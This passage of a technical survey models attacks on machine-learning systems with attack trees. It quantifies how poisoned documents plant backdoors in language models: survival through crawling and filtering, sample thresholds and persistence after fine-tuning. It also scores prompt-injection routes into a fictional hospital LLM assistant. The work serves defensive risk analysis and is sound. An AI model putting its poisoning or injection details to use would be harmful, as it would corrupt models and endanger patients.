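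Backdoors seldom reduce a model's performance on clean inputs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 0.945 and 0.968 regardless of how many poisoned samples were in the training data.

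Even so, too much poison can make a model misbehave without the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into models that operate software tools. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

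### The ordered tree

The following tree is for a backdoor. A diamond marks a step that the attacker normally neither controls nor observes:

- The deployed model misbehaves on an input with the trigger (SAND)
  - Reach a source from which the developer collects data
  - Get samples accepted there
  - Enough samples survive collection and filtering ◆
  - The developer trains on them ◆
  - The effect persists through later training ◆
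  - The model passes its tests and the developer deploys it ◆
  - The trigger appears in an input

For the other two goals, the last step is an ordinary input or one of the chosen inputs. The attacker can often check the second step by looking at the web page or database. It is usually harder to see what happens at the diamonds. One exception is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, which publishes what it has stored. Commercial crawlers generally do not. After deployment, the attacker can try the trigger, but cannot tell from a failure which step went wrong.

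The diamonds require no resources from the attacker, who cannot retry them at will. The failure-free models described earlier would treat them as certain and requiring no resources, the same mistake as in the software bug example.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured part of this tree for one source, the comments that visitors leave on web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted text into stored copies of pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and a public filtering pipeline kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained them. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is then

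$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The analyst can multiply these rates because each one is conditional on the steps before it. Graf and colleagues stress that they tested only one filtering pipeline, and that some sites may have protections against automated comments that aren't visible in a stored page.

### Nodes that need m of n samples

The attacker usually needs more than one sample to survive, but not all of them, so neither an OR node nor an AND node fits. The same was true of the altered ballots in the election example. Fault trees have a suitable node called a voting gate, which *BFL* (2022) defines as failing when at least $k$ of its $N$ children fail. In an attack tree, an m-of-n node is achieved when at least $m$ of its $n$ children are. An OR node is the case $m=1$, and an AND node is the case $m=n$.

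If each sample survives independently with probability $q$, the node has probability

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ survive}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

Take an invented case in which the attacker needs 100 surviving samples:

| Samples placed | Share the filter passes | Expected survivors | Probability of at least 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,200 | 10% | 120 | 0.98 |
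| 1,200 | 8% | 96 | 0.35 |
| 1,500 | 8% | 120 | 0.98 |

Near the threshold, a small change in the filter has a large effect on the attacker's probability of success. If an attacker places 1,200 samples and an analyst knows only that the filter passes between 8% and 10% of them, the analyst has to choose a probability between 0.35 and 0.98. The stricter filter has a much smaller effect on the attacker's effort, since placing 25% more samples restores the original probability.

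With 1,200 samples, AND and OR nodes would have to list about $10^{148}$ sets of 100, each a minimal attack. A program that looks for the cheapest minimal attack would also underestimate the cost. At one dollar per sample, it would report $100, but if an attacker placed only 100 samples, they would almost certainly not all survive.

The attacker is also at a disadvantage because they cannot see the filter's decisions. An attacker who could see them would stop once 100 samples had survived, after placing 1,000 on average, and would always succeed. One who has to choose the number in advance and places 1,000 succeeds only about half the time.

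The same correction applies to the estimate by Graf and colleagues, who divide the number of samples needed by the inclusion rate. For 250 samples, that gives about 190,000 pages, but an attacker who tried exactly that many would have only about an even chance of getting enough samples included. A 98% chance would take roughly 14% more pages if the outcomes were independent. But most of those attempts are on pages without comments, which the attacker can recognise and skip. The 3.4% should therefore be used to estimate how many pages the attacker has to look at, not the probability that a posted comment survives.

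### When the filter's decisions are correlated

A filter may treat all of the attacker's samples alike because they come from the same website or share the same format. Suppose the filter still passes 10% of samples on average, but its decisions depend on each other:

| Samples placed | Independent decisions | Passes 18% or 2% of the batch, equally likely | Passes or rejects the whole batch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
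| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,200 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Correlation between the filter's decisions on different samples helps an attacker who has few samples and hurts one who has many. If the filter makes a single decision about the whole batch, adding more samples of the same kind does not improve the attacker's odds. Adding a batch that looks different or comes from another source might, because the filter may judge it separately.

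In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such correlation. They studied tools that some website owners use to feed meaningless or false material to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They rebuilt one tool's page format and ran the pages through the filters for FineWeb, a public dataset of web text. The filters kept 91.9% of the pages, but changing one feature of the format reduced this to 16.4%. Removing duplicates would also eliminate most of the tool's output at once, because the 179 pages of it that Common Crawl had captured contained only 55 distinct documents.

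The choice of pipeline matters even more. Text from Poison Fountain, a tool its operator designed to corrupt training data, survived at a rate of 50.8% in one public pipeline, 13.0% in another and 0.1% in a third. If the attacker in the invented case placed 1,200 samples of this text, about 610, 156 or 1 would be expected to survive. With a threshold of 100, success would be nearly certain with either of the first two pipelines and nearly impossible with the third. The value at the node would then mostly reflect how likely the analyst thinks the developer is to use each pipeline, and the average of the three rates would be misleading.

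### A fixed number or a fixed fraction?

The threshold $m$ has to come from training experiments. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged researchers' long-standing assumption that $m$ is a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are hard to poison because their training sets are so big. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

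Researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on amounts of text suited to each size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, using three random starting points for each combination. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not.

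For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If the fraction had determined success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general language model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

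Experiments in 2026 support the importance of the number but not any particular value:

| Experiment | Too few samples | Enough samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 100 | 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in most runs |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, training a small add-on to a 1.5-billion-parameter model | | 23 |
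| The same experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model | | 15 or fewer |

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this criterion, and success showed no steady trend with the fraction of examples that were poisoned. However, their largest clean set was only four times the size of their smallest, so their experiment is a weaker test of whether the fraction matters than the one by Souly and colleagues. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting point produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time, so the leaf's value there is a probability over training runs.

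An analyst should therefore not enter $m = 250$ for every backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments only made models produce gibberish, and that those models were much smaller than the leading ones. Their result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour like stealing data. Hu and colleagues tried a harder goal, getting a computer-operating model to run a harmful command. With 2,500 documents, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. That figure comes from a single training run.

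The fraction does seem to matter when the goal is to lower general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their training text was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed

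$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They prove that $a$ would normally be 2 if the trained model changed smoothly with the amount of poison. Their experiments gave non-integer values, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of the information in the data. Ten times as much clean data would cut the damage from a fixed number of poisoned samples to a tenth if $a$ were 1, and to a hundredth if it were 2. But $C$ and $a$ both changed with model size and training time, so the poisoned fraction alone does not determine the damage.

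The difference may arise because clean data rarely contains the trigger and so does little to correct a backdoor, whereas every clean example helps general quality.

The same filter can therefore have different effects on the two goals. A filter that keeps 10% of all documents, clean and poisoned alike, removes 90% of the attacker's samples but leaves their fraction unchanged. It could stop a backdoor that needs a certain number of samples, but it would do little against an attack that depends on the fraction. Some filters reduce neither the number nor the fraction by much. Zhang and colleagues found that a public pipeline for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code, because it checked the code's form and not its correctness.

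### Whether the effect persists

A model that has learned the attacker's behaviour may lose it during later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean examples afterward reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training sequence used for commercial models.

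Hu and colleagues tested a full sequence of training stages on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. For one kind of trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after two further stages. For another kind, the success rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Both rates were low right after the initial training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which it would receive requests. A developer who tested only then could have missed the backdoor.

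Graf and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result for a different goal, using poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the share of comparisons that favoured the attacker's company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models. The value of the persistence leaf depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how the developer trains it afterward.

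This leaf also limits what the attacker can gain by placing more samples. In the invented case, the developer uses the filtered data with probability 0.5, the effect persists with probability 0.3, and the other steps always succeed. With 1,000 samples, the attack succeeds with probability $0.52 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.08$. With 1,200, the probability is 0.15, and more samples cannot raise it above that. This limit applies when persistence does not depend on how many samples survive. If more survivors make the effect last longer, the analyst needs separate branches for different numbers of survivors.

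### What poisoning has cost

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known prices for data poisoning. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, so anyone who buys one of those domains can change its images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. In the smaller one, LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, at around 0.15 cents each.

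The attacker can be certain of this step in the tree because the list is public. The attacker can see that the address is in the dataset and knows that anyone who later downloads the full dataset will request the image. A comment on a random web page might never be collected.

The $60 is not the price of a successful attack. To make a model misclassify particular images, Carlini and colleagues needed to control images with suitable captions. They budgeted $1,000 for the domains and simulated the attack on a local copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 60% of the time. They describe training a single model for this test, so the 60% is probably the share of targets for which the attack worked, not a probability over training runs.

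The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the method on the two datasets they checked. After they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets in their study, six adopted a check that detects altered images, so the 2023 attack prices no longer apply to users who run the check.

Poisoning tools have since come into public use, but researchers have traced only small amounts of their output. Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched FineWeb for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. The archives they searched held 36 pages from one such maze, and one of these had reached FineWeb, which is consistent with the 3% survival rate they measured for such pages. They did not train models on this material, and they could not see what commercial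 crawlers had collected.

### Dividing the data among several models

An m-of-n node can also describe a defence. A developer can divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and take a majority vote of their predictions. The attacker then has to corrupt a majority of the models, such as 11 of 21, to change the answer.

Developers usually divide the data at random or by a fixed rule that spreads the poison about evenly. Bena and colleagues questioned whether this is always best. Their method gives each training example a risk score based, for instance, on how close it is to examples of the opposite class. One version spreads the risky examples evenly, and another sends the riskiest to a single model, which has only one vote.

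Suppose an attacker mislabels 60 examples, and a model becomes unreliable once its share of the data contains 15 of them. If the developer divides the data evenly among three models, each receives 20 mislabelled examples and all three become unreliable. If the risk score identifies 45 of the mislabelled examples and the developer sends these to one model, the other two receive at most eight each and can outvote it. With five models, an even division gives each only 12, and none becomes unreliable. Concentrating the poison is therefore useful mainly when an even division would push most of the models past the threshold.

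Bena and colleagues tested their method on attacks that mislabel examples of one class, for example to make a detector miss malware. The attacker mislabelled between 2% and 11% of the training data, and the developer used between 3 and 33 models on two datasets (Bena, 2025, *New Paper Accepted*). The attacks mainly reduced recall, the share of the target class that a model finds.

The method was more robust than existing ways of dividing the data, even with a moderate number of models, but only when the training set was already sufficiently robust. The team also tried an ideal version that was given the exact set of poisoned examples. This version worked well on Spambase, a set of emails, but not on Musk2, the other dataset, which Bena describes as very weak, so a better risk score would not have solved the problem on Musk2.

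These results apply to small classifiers and to attackers who control several percent of the data. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied needed a far smaller share, and training even three large language models instead of one would be expensive.

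## Defence nodes and partial defences

In the calculations so far, a defence changed the value of a leaf. For example, a data filter lowered the share of poisoned samples that survive, and a query limit set the value of some attacks to zero. An attack-defense tree instead shows each defence as its own node, along with the attacker's ways around it. The standard rules for these trees suit defences that either stop an attack completely or fail, but most defences for machine learning models only make an attack succeed less often.

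### Two players in one tree

*Foundations of Attack-Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) proposed the formal definition, and their *Attack-defense trees* (2014) expanded it. Every node in the tree belongs to one of two players, an attacker or a defender. A node can have several children that belong to the same player and refine its goal through OR or AND, as in an ordinary attack tree. It can also have one child that belongs to the other player and represents a countermeasure. The other player can refine the countermeasure into subgoals, and the first player can counter it in turn.

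The root can belong to either player. In an example from Kordy and colleagues, the root belongs to a data centre that wants to keep its customers' data confidential. The centre requires passwords, but attackers guess them from a dictionary, so the centre requires complicated ones. Employees then write the passwords on notes, which an attacker can find. The centre also hires a security guard, who carries keys to every room and so becomes a target for bribery and theft.

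A tree for copying a model through queries could have the same alternating structure:

- Copy the model through queries (attacker)
  - Block accounts that send too many queries (defender)
    - Spread the queries over several accounts (attacker)
      - Recognise accounts that belong to the same person (defender)

A node with a countermeasure counts as achieved if its own goal is achieved and the countermeasure is not. If $a$ stands for the attack and $d$ for the defence, this is $a \wedge \neg d$, or "attack and not defence". Writing $C$, $L$, $M$ and $R$ for the four nodes from top to bottom, the attacker succeeds if

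$$C \wedge \neg\big(L \wedge \neg(M \wedge \neg R)\big)$$

An attacker with several accounts therefore defeats the query limit, unless the owner recognises that the accounts belong together.

According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), adding defence nodes does not make such calculations computationally harder. In *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved that an attack–defence tree can be converted into a game in which two players take turns and exactly one wins, and that the game can be converted back into a tree. The equivalence covers only who wins, so it cannot represent a defence that only reduces the attacker's chance of winning.

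For probabilities, the matching rule is

$$p = p_a\,(1-p_d)$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that the attack would succeed without the defence and $p_d$ is the chance that the defence works. Suppose the attacker could copy an unprotected model with probability 0.9, the query limit works with probability 0.95, the attacker can get enough accounts with probability 0.8, and the owner recognises them with probability 0.5. Working upward from the bottom, the extra accounts help with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, the limit holds with probability $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$, and the attacker copies the model with probability $0.9 \times 0.43 = 0.39$.

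In their paper on quantitative questions, Kordy and colleagues warn that this upward pass is valid only if the actions are independent. Here they probably are not, because an attacker who opens thousands of accounts is easier to recognise than one who opens two.

In cost calculations, the standard method treats a defence as completely effective. In an example from the same paper, an attacker can take over a server as an insider for €300, steal the machine for €400, or attack from outside. Because a firewall counters the outside attack, Kordy and colleagues remove that branch before calculating the cost and report a minimum of €300. If the outside attack cost €20 per try and the firewall let one try in ten through at random, an attacker who kept trying would succeed for €200 on average, making the removed branch cheaper than the other two.

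### When a defence only lowers a rate

Adversarial training is a typical partial defence. Suppose altered images fool an ordinary classifier 60% of the time and an adversarially trained one 20% of the time. The formula "attack and not defence" has no place for the 20%, because the attack always fails when the defence node is true. An analyst could get the right answer by giving the defence a probability of two-thirds, since $0.6 \times (1 - 2/3) = 0.2$. In general, if the attack succeeds with probability $p_0$ without the defence and $p_1$ with it, the required value is

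$$d = 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

This is the proportion by which the defence reduces the attack's success rate. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the defence is in place, which the owner may know to be 1. It also differs from one attack to another, so a single value at the defence node cannot serve a whole tree:

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with it | $d$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
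| First invented attack | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Second invented attack | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| SimBA on the clothing classifier, as estimated earlier | 0.62 | 0.95 | −0.53 |

The last value is negative because adversarial training apparently made that attack more effective. A probability cannot be negative, so the standard rule cannot represent a defence that helps some attackers. The first two rows show a more common problem, in which an attacker who can use either method would choose the first before the defence and the second afterward, so the best single attack falls from 0.60 to 0.24, not to 0.20.

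It is safer to store both success rates at the attack leaf and use the defence node only to choose between them. If the defence is in operation with probability $q$, then

$$p = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1$$

Suppose a car maker has installed the adversarially trained classifier in 80% of its cars. For the first attack, a randomly chosen car misreads the image with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. An analyst who entered 0.8 as the defence's probability in the standard rule would get $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, which would be correct only if the updated cars were immune.

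Repeated attempts can remove most of a partial defence's benefit. If the defence cuts the success probability of each independent try from 0.6 to 0.2, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds falls only from almost 1 to 0.89. If the defence instead makes 80% of images permanently safe, retrying does not help the attacker.

Two partial defences may also miss mostly the same attacks, like the two email filters in the earlier example, so the owner has to test them together. The results depend on which attacks the test uses, because defences generally look stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against attackers who adapt to them.

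### Costs for both sides

An owner also has to decide which defences are worth buying. Most earlier methods assign costs only to the attacker's steps. Copae and colleagues assign costs to defences as well and calculate a Pareto front between the two, which shows how expensive the owner can make the cheapest attack for each amount spent on defence. The owner chooses defences first, then the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works.

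In one of their examples, the attacker can take a step that costs 5 or another that costs 10. The owner can block the first for 4 and the second for 8:

| Defences | Owner's cost | Cheapest attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Block the first step | 4 | 10 |
| Block the second step | 8 | 5 |
| Block both | 12 | Impossible |

The front contains every row except the third, in which the owner spends 8 to block a step that the attacker would not have used.

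They also analyse a published tree about stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. An earlier analysis had given a single cost for the attacker, which in effect assumes that the owner can afford every defence. The front shows what smaller budgets can achieve, and it depends on how the analyst treats a shared step. If the thief must carry out the same phishing attack twice, once for a username and once for a password, the points are (0, 90), (30, 150) and (50, 165), with the owner's cost first. If one phishing attack yields both, they are (0, 80), (20, 90) and (50, 140). The best first purchase is a keypad cover in the first case and a cheaper defence, presumably text-message authentication, in the second.

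In this framework a defence disables a step outright, and Copae and colleagues leave steps that may fail to future work. An analyst can still include some partial defences by converting success rates into costs. Recall the malicious file from the earlier example. An attacker who keeps trying pays the cost of a step divided by its probability of success. Suppose the owner can buy two defences, with invented prices and effects:

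- Adversarial training costs 10,000. It lowers the success rate of querying the live model from 0.3 to 0.1, and that of a file prepared on a copy from 0.7 to 0.5.
- Returning only labels, without confidence scores, costs 3,000. It lowers the chance of making a good copy from 0.6 to 0.2 and does not affect the other steps.

The attacker's expected costs are then:

| Defences | Owner's cost | Query the live model | Copy and prepare | Cheapest attack |
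|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 2,667 | 4,048 | 2,667 |
| Labels only | 3,000 | 2,667 | 10,714 | 2,667 |
| Adversarial training | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,333 | 4,333 |
| Both | 13,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 |

```
cheapest attack
8,000 |                                  *
6,000 |
4,000 |                          *
2,000 *       o
    0 +----------------------------------
      0     3,000             10,000  13,000   owner's cost
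```

Returning only labels is useless on its own, because the attacker would query the live model anyway. Once adversarial training makes querying the live model expensive, the attacker switches to copying it, and the same 3,000 nearly doubles the cost of the cheapest attack. Adversarial training alone makes the attack unprofitable if success is worth 4,000 to the attacker, but the owner needs both defences if it is worth 6,000.

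With ordinary defence nodes, an analyst who treated adversarial training as a block would conclude that spending 10,000 makes the attack impossible, because the defence affects a necessary step on each route. The analyst can avoid this by giving the attacker two versions of each affected step under an OR node, a cheap one that the defence disables and an expensive one that always remains. This does not work for a defence that makes a step easier. Adversarial training also now disables two leaves, so a simple upward pass would count its cost to the owner twice. Copae and colleagues' method based on decision diagrams counts it once.

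With $n$ defences there are $2^n$ combinations, and Copae and colleagues construct a tree in which all of them lie on the front. They expect the front to be much smaller in practice. In the bank-account tree, for example, the owner has at least three defences, and so at least eight combinations, but the front has only three points.

### A hospital assistant scored with CVSS

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) contains the most detailed published attack-defense trees for a system built on a language model, a fictional hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application passes each question to an orchestrator, a program that plans the work, fetches health records, calls outside tools such as translators, and sends prompts to the language model.

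They draw one tree for each of three goals:

- intervene in medical procedures, for example by changing a treatment recommendation (5 branches);
- leak health records (3 branches);
- disrupt access to the records (7 branches).

In most branches, the attacker must first meet a precondition, such as control over what reaches the model, and then carry out an execution step, such as injecting a malicious instruction. These two parts form a SAND node. Separating them helps an owner see whether a defence keeps attackers away from the model or makes the model harder to exploit once they reach it.

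The leaves carry scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard that security teams use to rate software flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi match each leaf to one or more similar flaws in the public CVE catalogue and take over their ratings. They use only the exploitability score, which depends on four questions:

| Question | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| How close must the attacker be? (AV) | Anywhere on the network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
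| How complex is the attack? (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| What privileges does the attacker need first? (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Must a legitimate user do something? (UI) | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

The score is

$$E = 8.22 \times \text{AV} \times \text{AC} \times \text{PR} \times \text{UI}$$

The easiest possible attack scores $8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 3.89$, the maximum. An OR node takes the highest score among its children, because the attacker chooses the easiest option. AND and SAND nodes take the lowest, because the hardest step determines how difficult the whole attack is.

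Impact is assigned only at the root, unlike in the cost-damage analysis described earlier, where intermediate nodes could also cause damage. Nagaraja and Bahsi do this to avoid counting the same harm several times along a path and to reuse the same subtree under different goals. Each goal has a high impact on one property: integrity for medical procedures, confidentiality for leaked records, and availability for disrupted access. The impact is therefore $6.42 \times 0.56 = 3.60$ in every case. Adding the path's exploitability and rounding up to one decimal place gives the base score, which is at most 10.

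### The prompt-injection branch

In the tree for medical procedures, an attacker has five ways to gain control over the prompts. Any one of them is enough:

| Entrance | Score | Defences | New score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | Stronger login, short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Be an authorised user with bad intentions | 2.84 | Narrower permissions for users | 1.23 |
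| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Narrower permissions for keys | 0.90 |
| Intercept the connection | 2.22 | Stricter encryption checks | 1.62 |

Without defences, the easiest entrance scores 3.89. Injecting the instruction also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Nagaraja and Bahsi then compare four sets of defences, rating the cost of each control from 1 (very low) to 4 (high):

| What the owner hardens | Easiest entrance | Injection | Path | Base score | Cost levels |
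|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All five entrances | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| The injection step | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All entrances and the injection step | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The owner hardens the injection step by cleaning incoming text, separating instructions from data, and filtering attempts to override the system's rules. In the last row, a person must also approve high-impact actions. The figures in both tables are calculated correctly from the CVSS weights.

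Each defence here is partial, since it lowers a score without removing the node. But the weights allow only coarse reductions. All three automatic defences for the injection step change its complexity from low to high, which multiplies the score by $0.44/0.77$, or about 0.57, so adding a second or third has no further effect. Separating instructions from data, which has a cost level of 1, would by itself give the same 2.22 as the full set. A defence that cut successful injections from 50% to 40% would also get the same score as one that cut them to 1% if the analyst rated the attack's complexity as high in both cases.

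Defences that detect attacks, such as logging, alerts and prompt monitoring, do not change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave out their effect because these defences do not make a single successful attack harder. But detection may matter more than anything else when the attacker can retry. In the earlier model where capture ends the attack, an attacker with a 3% chance of success and a 1% chance of capture per try eventually succeeds 75% of the time. Raising the chance of capture to 9% lowers this to 25%, even though each try is still as likely to succeed. Attack countermeasure trees, an alternative to attack-defense trees, have separate nodes for detection and mitigation, but *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* points out that they do not let the defender refine a defence or the attacker counter it.

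### Testing the minimum and majority rules

Human approval has the highest cost level of all the defences, but adding it to the hardened entrances leaves the path at 1.62. The entrances already score 1.62, and under the minimum rule a SAND node takes the lower of its two values. The orchestration branch, where the attacker tampers with the assistant's planning of tasks, also scores 1.62 whether its entrances, its execution step or both are hardened.

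Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as an advantage because it discourages the owner from paying twice for the same reduction. Their view is reasonable if the score measures the skill an attacker needs, since someone who can manage the hardest step can manage the others, but it is wrong if each step may fail by chance. Suppose an attacker gets through a hardened entrance with probability 0.2 and then injects an instruction successfully with probability 0.5. If human approval lowers the second probability to 0.25, the minimum remains 0.2, but the product falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so half as many attacks succeed. The product may overstate the benefit of the second layer if the same attackers tend to get past both layers, but the minimum leaves out that benefit entirely.

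In a second rule, Nagaraja and Bahsi set the complexity of the injection step to the most common complexity among the entrances, counting ties as high. They argue that an attacker who enters through a fragile, complicated route will also find the next step harder. They call the treatment of ties conservative, but high complexity lowers the exploitability score, so counting ties as high makes the system look safer.

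Their illustration has two entrances, both of low complexity. When the owner hardens one, there is a tie between low and high, so the next step's complexity becomes high and its score falls from 2.84 to 1.62. The path's score can fall as a result, even though an attacker can still use the other entrance as before.

The same thing can happen with the five entrances to the hospital assistant. Suppose the owner buys only short-lived sessions and better protection against malicious software on users' computers. The scores for those two entrances fall to 1.62 and 2.22. Three of the five entrances now have high complexity, because intercepting the connection already did, so the score for the injection step falls to 2.22 and the path scores

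$$\min(2.84,\ 2.22) = 2.22$$

But neither defence affects a malicious authorised user. Their entrance still scores 2.84 and has low complexity, and the injection step is as easy as before, so the path should score 2.84.

New entrances can also lower the score. If someone discovered three more entrances, all of high complexity, there would be four of high complexity and four of low. This tie would reduce the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22, even though the attacker would only have gained options. The weighted averages in the evasion tree had a similar fault.

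An analyst can avoid the problem by scoring each entrance together with the injection step as it would be for an attacker who came in that way, then taking the highest result:

$$E_{\text{path}} = \max_i\ \min\big(E(p_i),\ E(V \text{ after } p_i)\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is an entrance and $V$ is the injection step. This rule matches the published path scores in all five rows of the table. It gives 2.84 for the authorised user. Adding an entrance can never lower its result.

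Single-branch scores can also mislead readers about how much safer the system has become. The root is an OR node over five branches, and three of the others also score 3.89. If the owner hardens only the prompt-injection branch, the root's exploitability remains 3.89. An attacker who wants to change a patient's treatment can tamper with the orchestrator instead.

### Why most branches score 7.5

Before any defences, 13 of the 15 branches across the three trees have a base score of 7.5, so the score does little to help an owner decide which branch to deal with first. The other two branches are intercepting the web connection (5.9) and flooding the model with prompts (6.5).

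Nagaraja and Bahsi chose attacks that are possible over a network, have low complexity, and need no privileges or help from a user. Every goal has a high impact on exactly one property, and they assume that the owner has not installed any defences. They consider the score less important than how much it falls when the owner adds defences, and point out that the trees show different weaknesses behind identical scores.

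The rules for combining scores add to the clustering. If one entrance and one execution step in a branch both have the maximum score of 3.89, the whole branch does too, however hard the other options are. The scale is also coarse. For attacks over a network, the formula can produce only ten different exploitability scores, and with the impact fixed at 3.60, the base score always falls between 4.2 and 7.5.

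One of the 13 scores may be too high. To tamper with the model, an attacker needs access to its files, and the system must lack integrity checks. The results for the orchestration branch imply a score of 2.84 for the lack of integrity checks, and the model-tampering branch uses the same CVE entry. If both conditions are necessary, the minimum rule gives 2.84 for the path and a base score of 6.5.

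A 2024 study by Bahar and Wazan found that CVSS ratings vary too little between attacks on language models to be useful. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite the study and reply that combining attacks into paths would reveal differences that the individual ratings miss. Their own results before treatment give little support to this, since nearly all the paths have the same score. They acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 cannot represent some important features of language-model systems, such as tools that call each other in endless loops, and suggest trying the more detailed version 4.0.

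The ratings omit some relevant facts about a model. For example, an attacker can extract patient records from a language model only if the model memorised them during training. CVSS describes the attacker's access and effort, so Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that the model has memorised the records. A defence that reduced memorisation by 90% would therefore not change the exploitability score.

In a companion study of the same assistant, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use a simpler method. They rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. They base likelihood on how much technical skill and knowledge of hospital procedures the most feasible attack requires. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores $4 \times 5 = 20$, corrupted medication advice $4 \times 4 = 16$, unauthorised procedures $3 \times 4 = 12$, and confusion between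 patients' records $3 \times 3 = 9$.

The two studies rank the branches for medical procedures differently:

| Branch | Likelihood (1–5) | CVSS exploitability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Mismanaged sessions | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Intercepting the connection | 3 | 2.22 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Model tampering | 2–3 | 3.89 |

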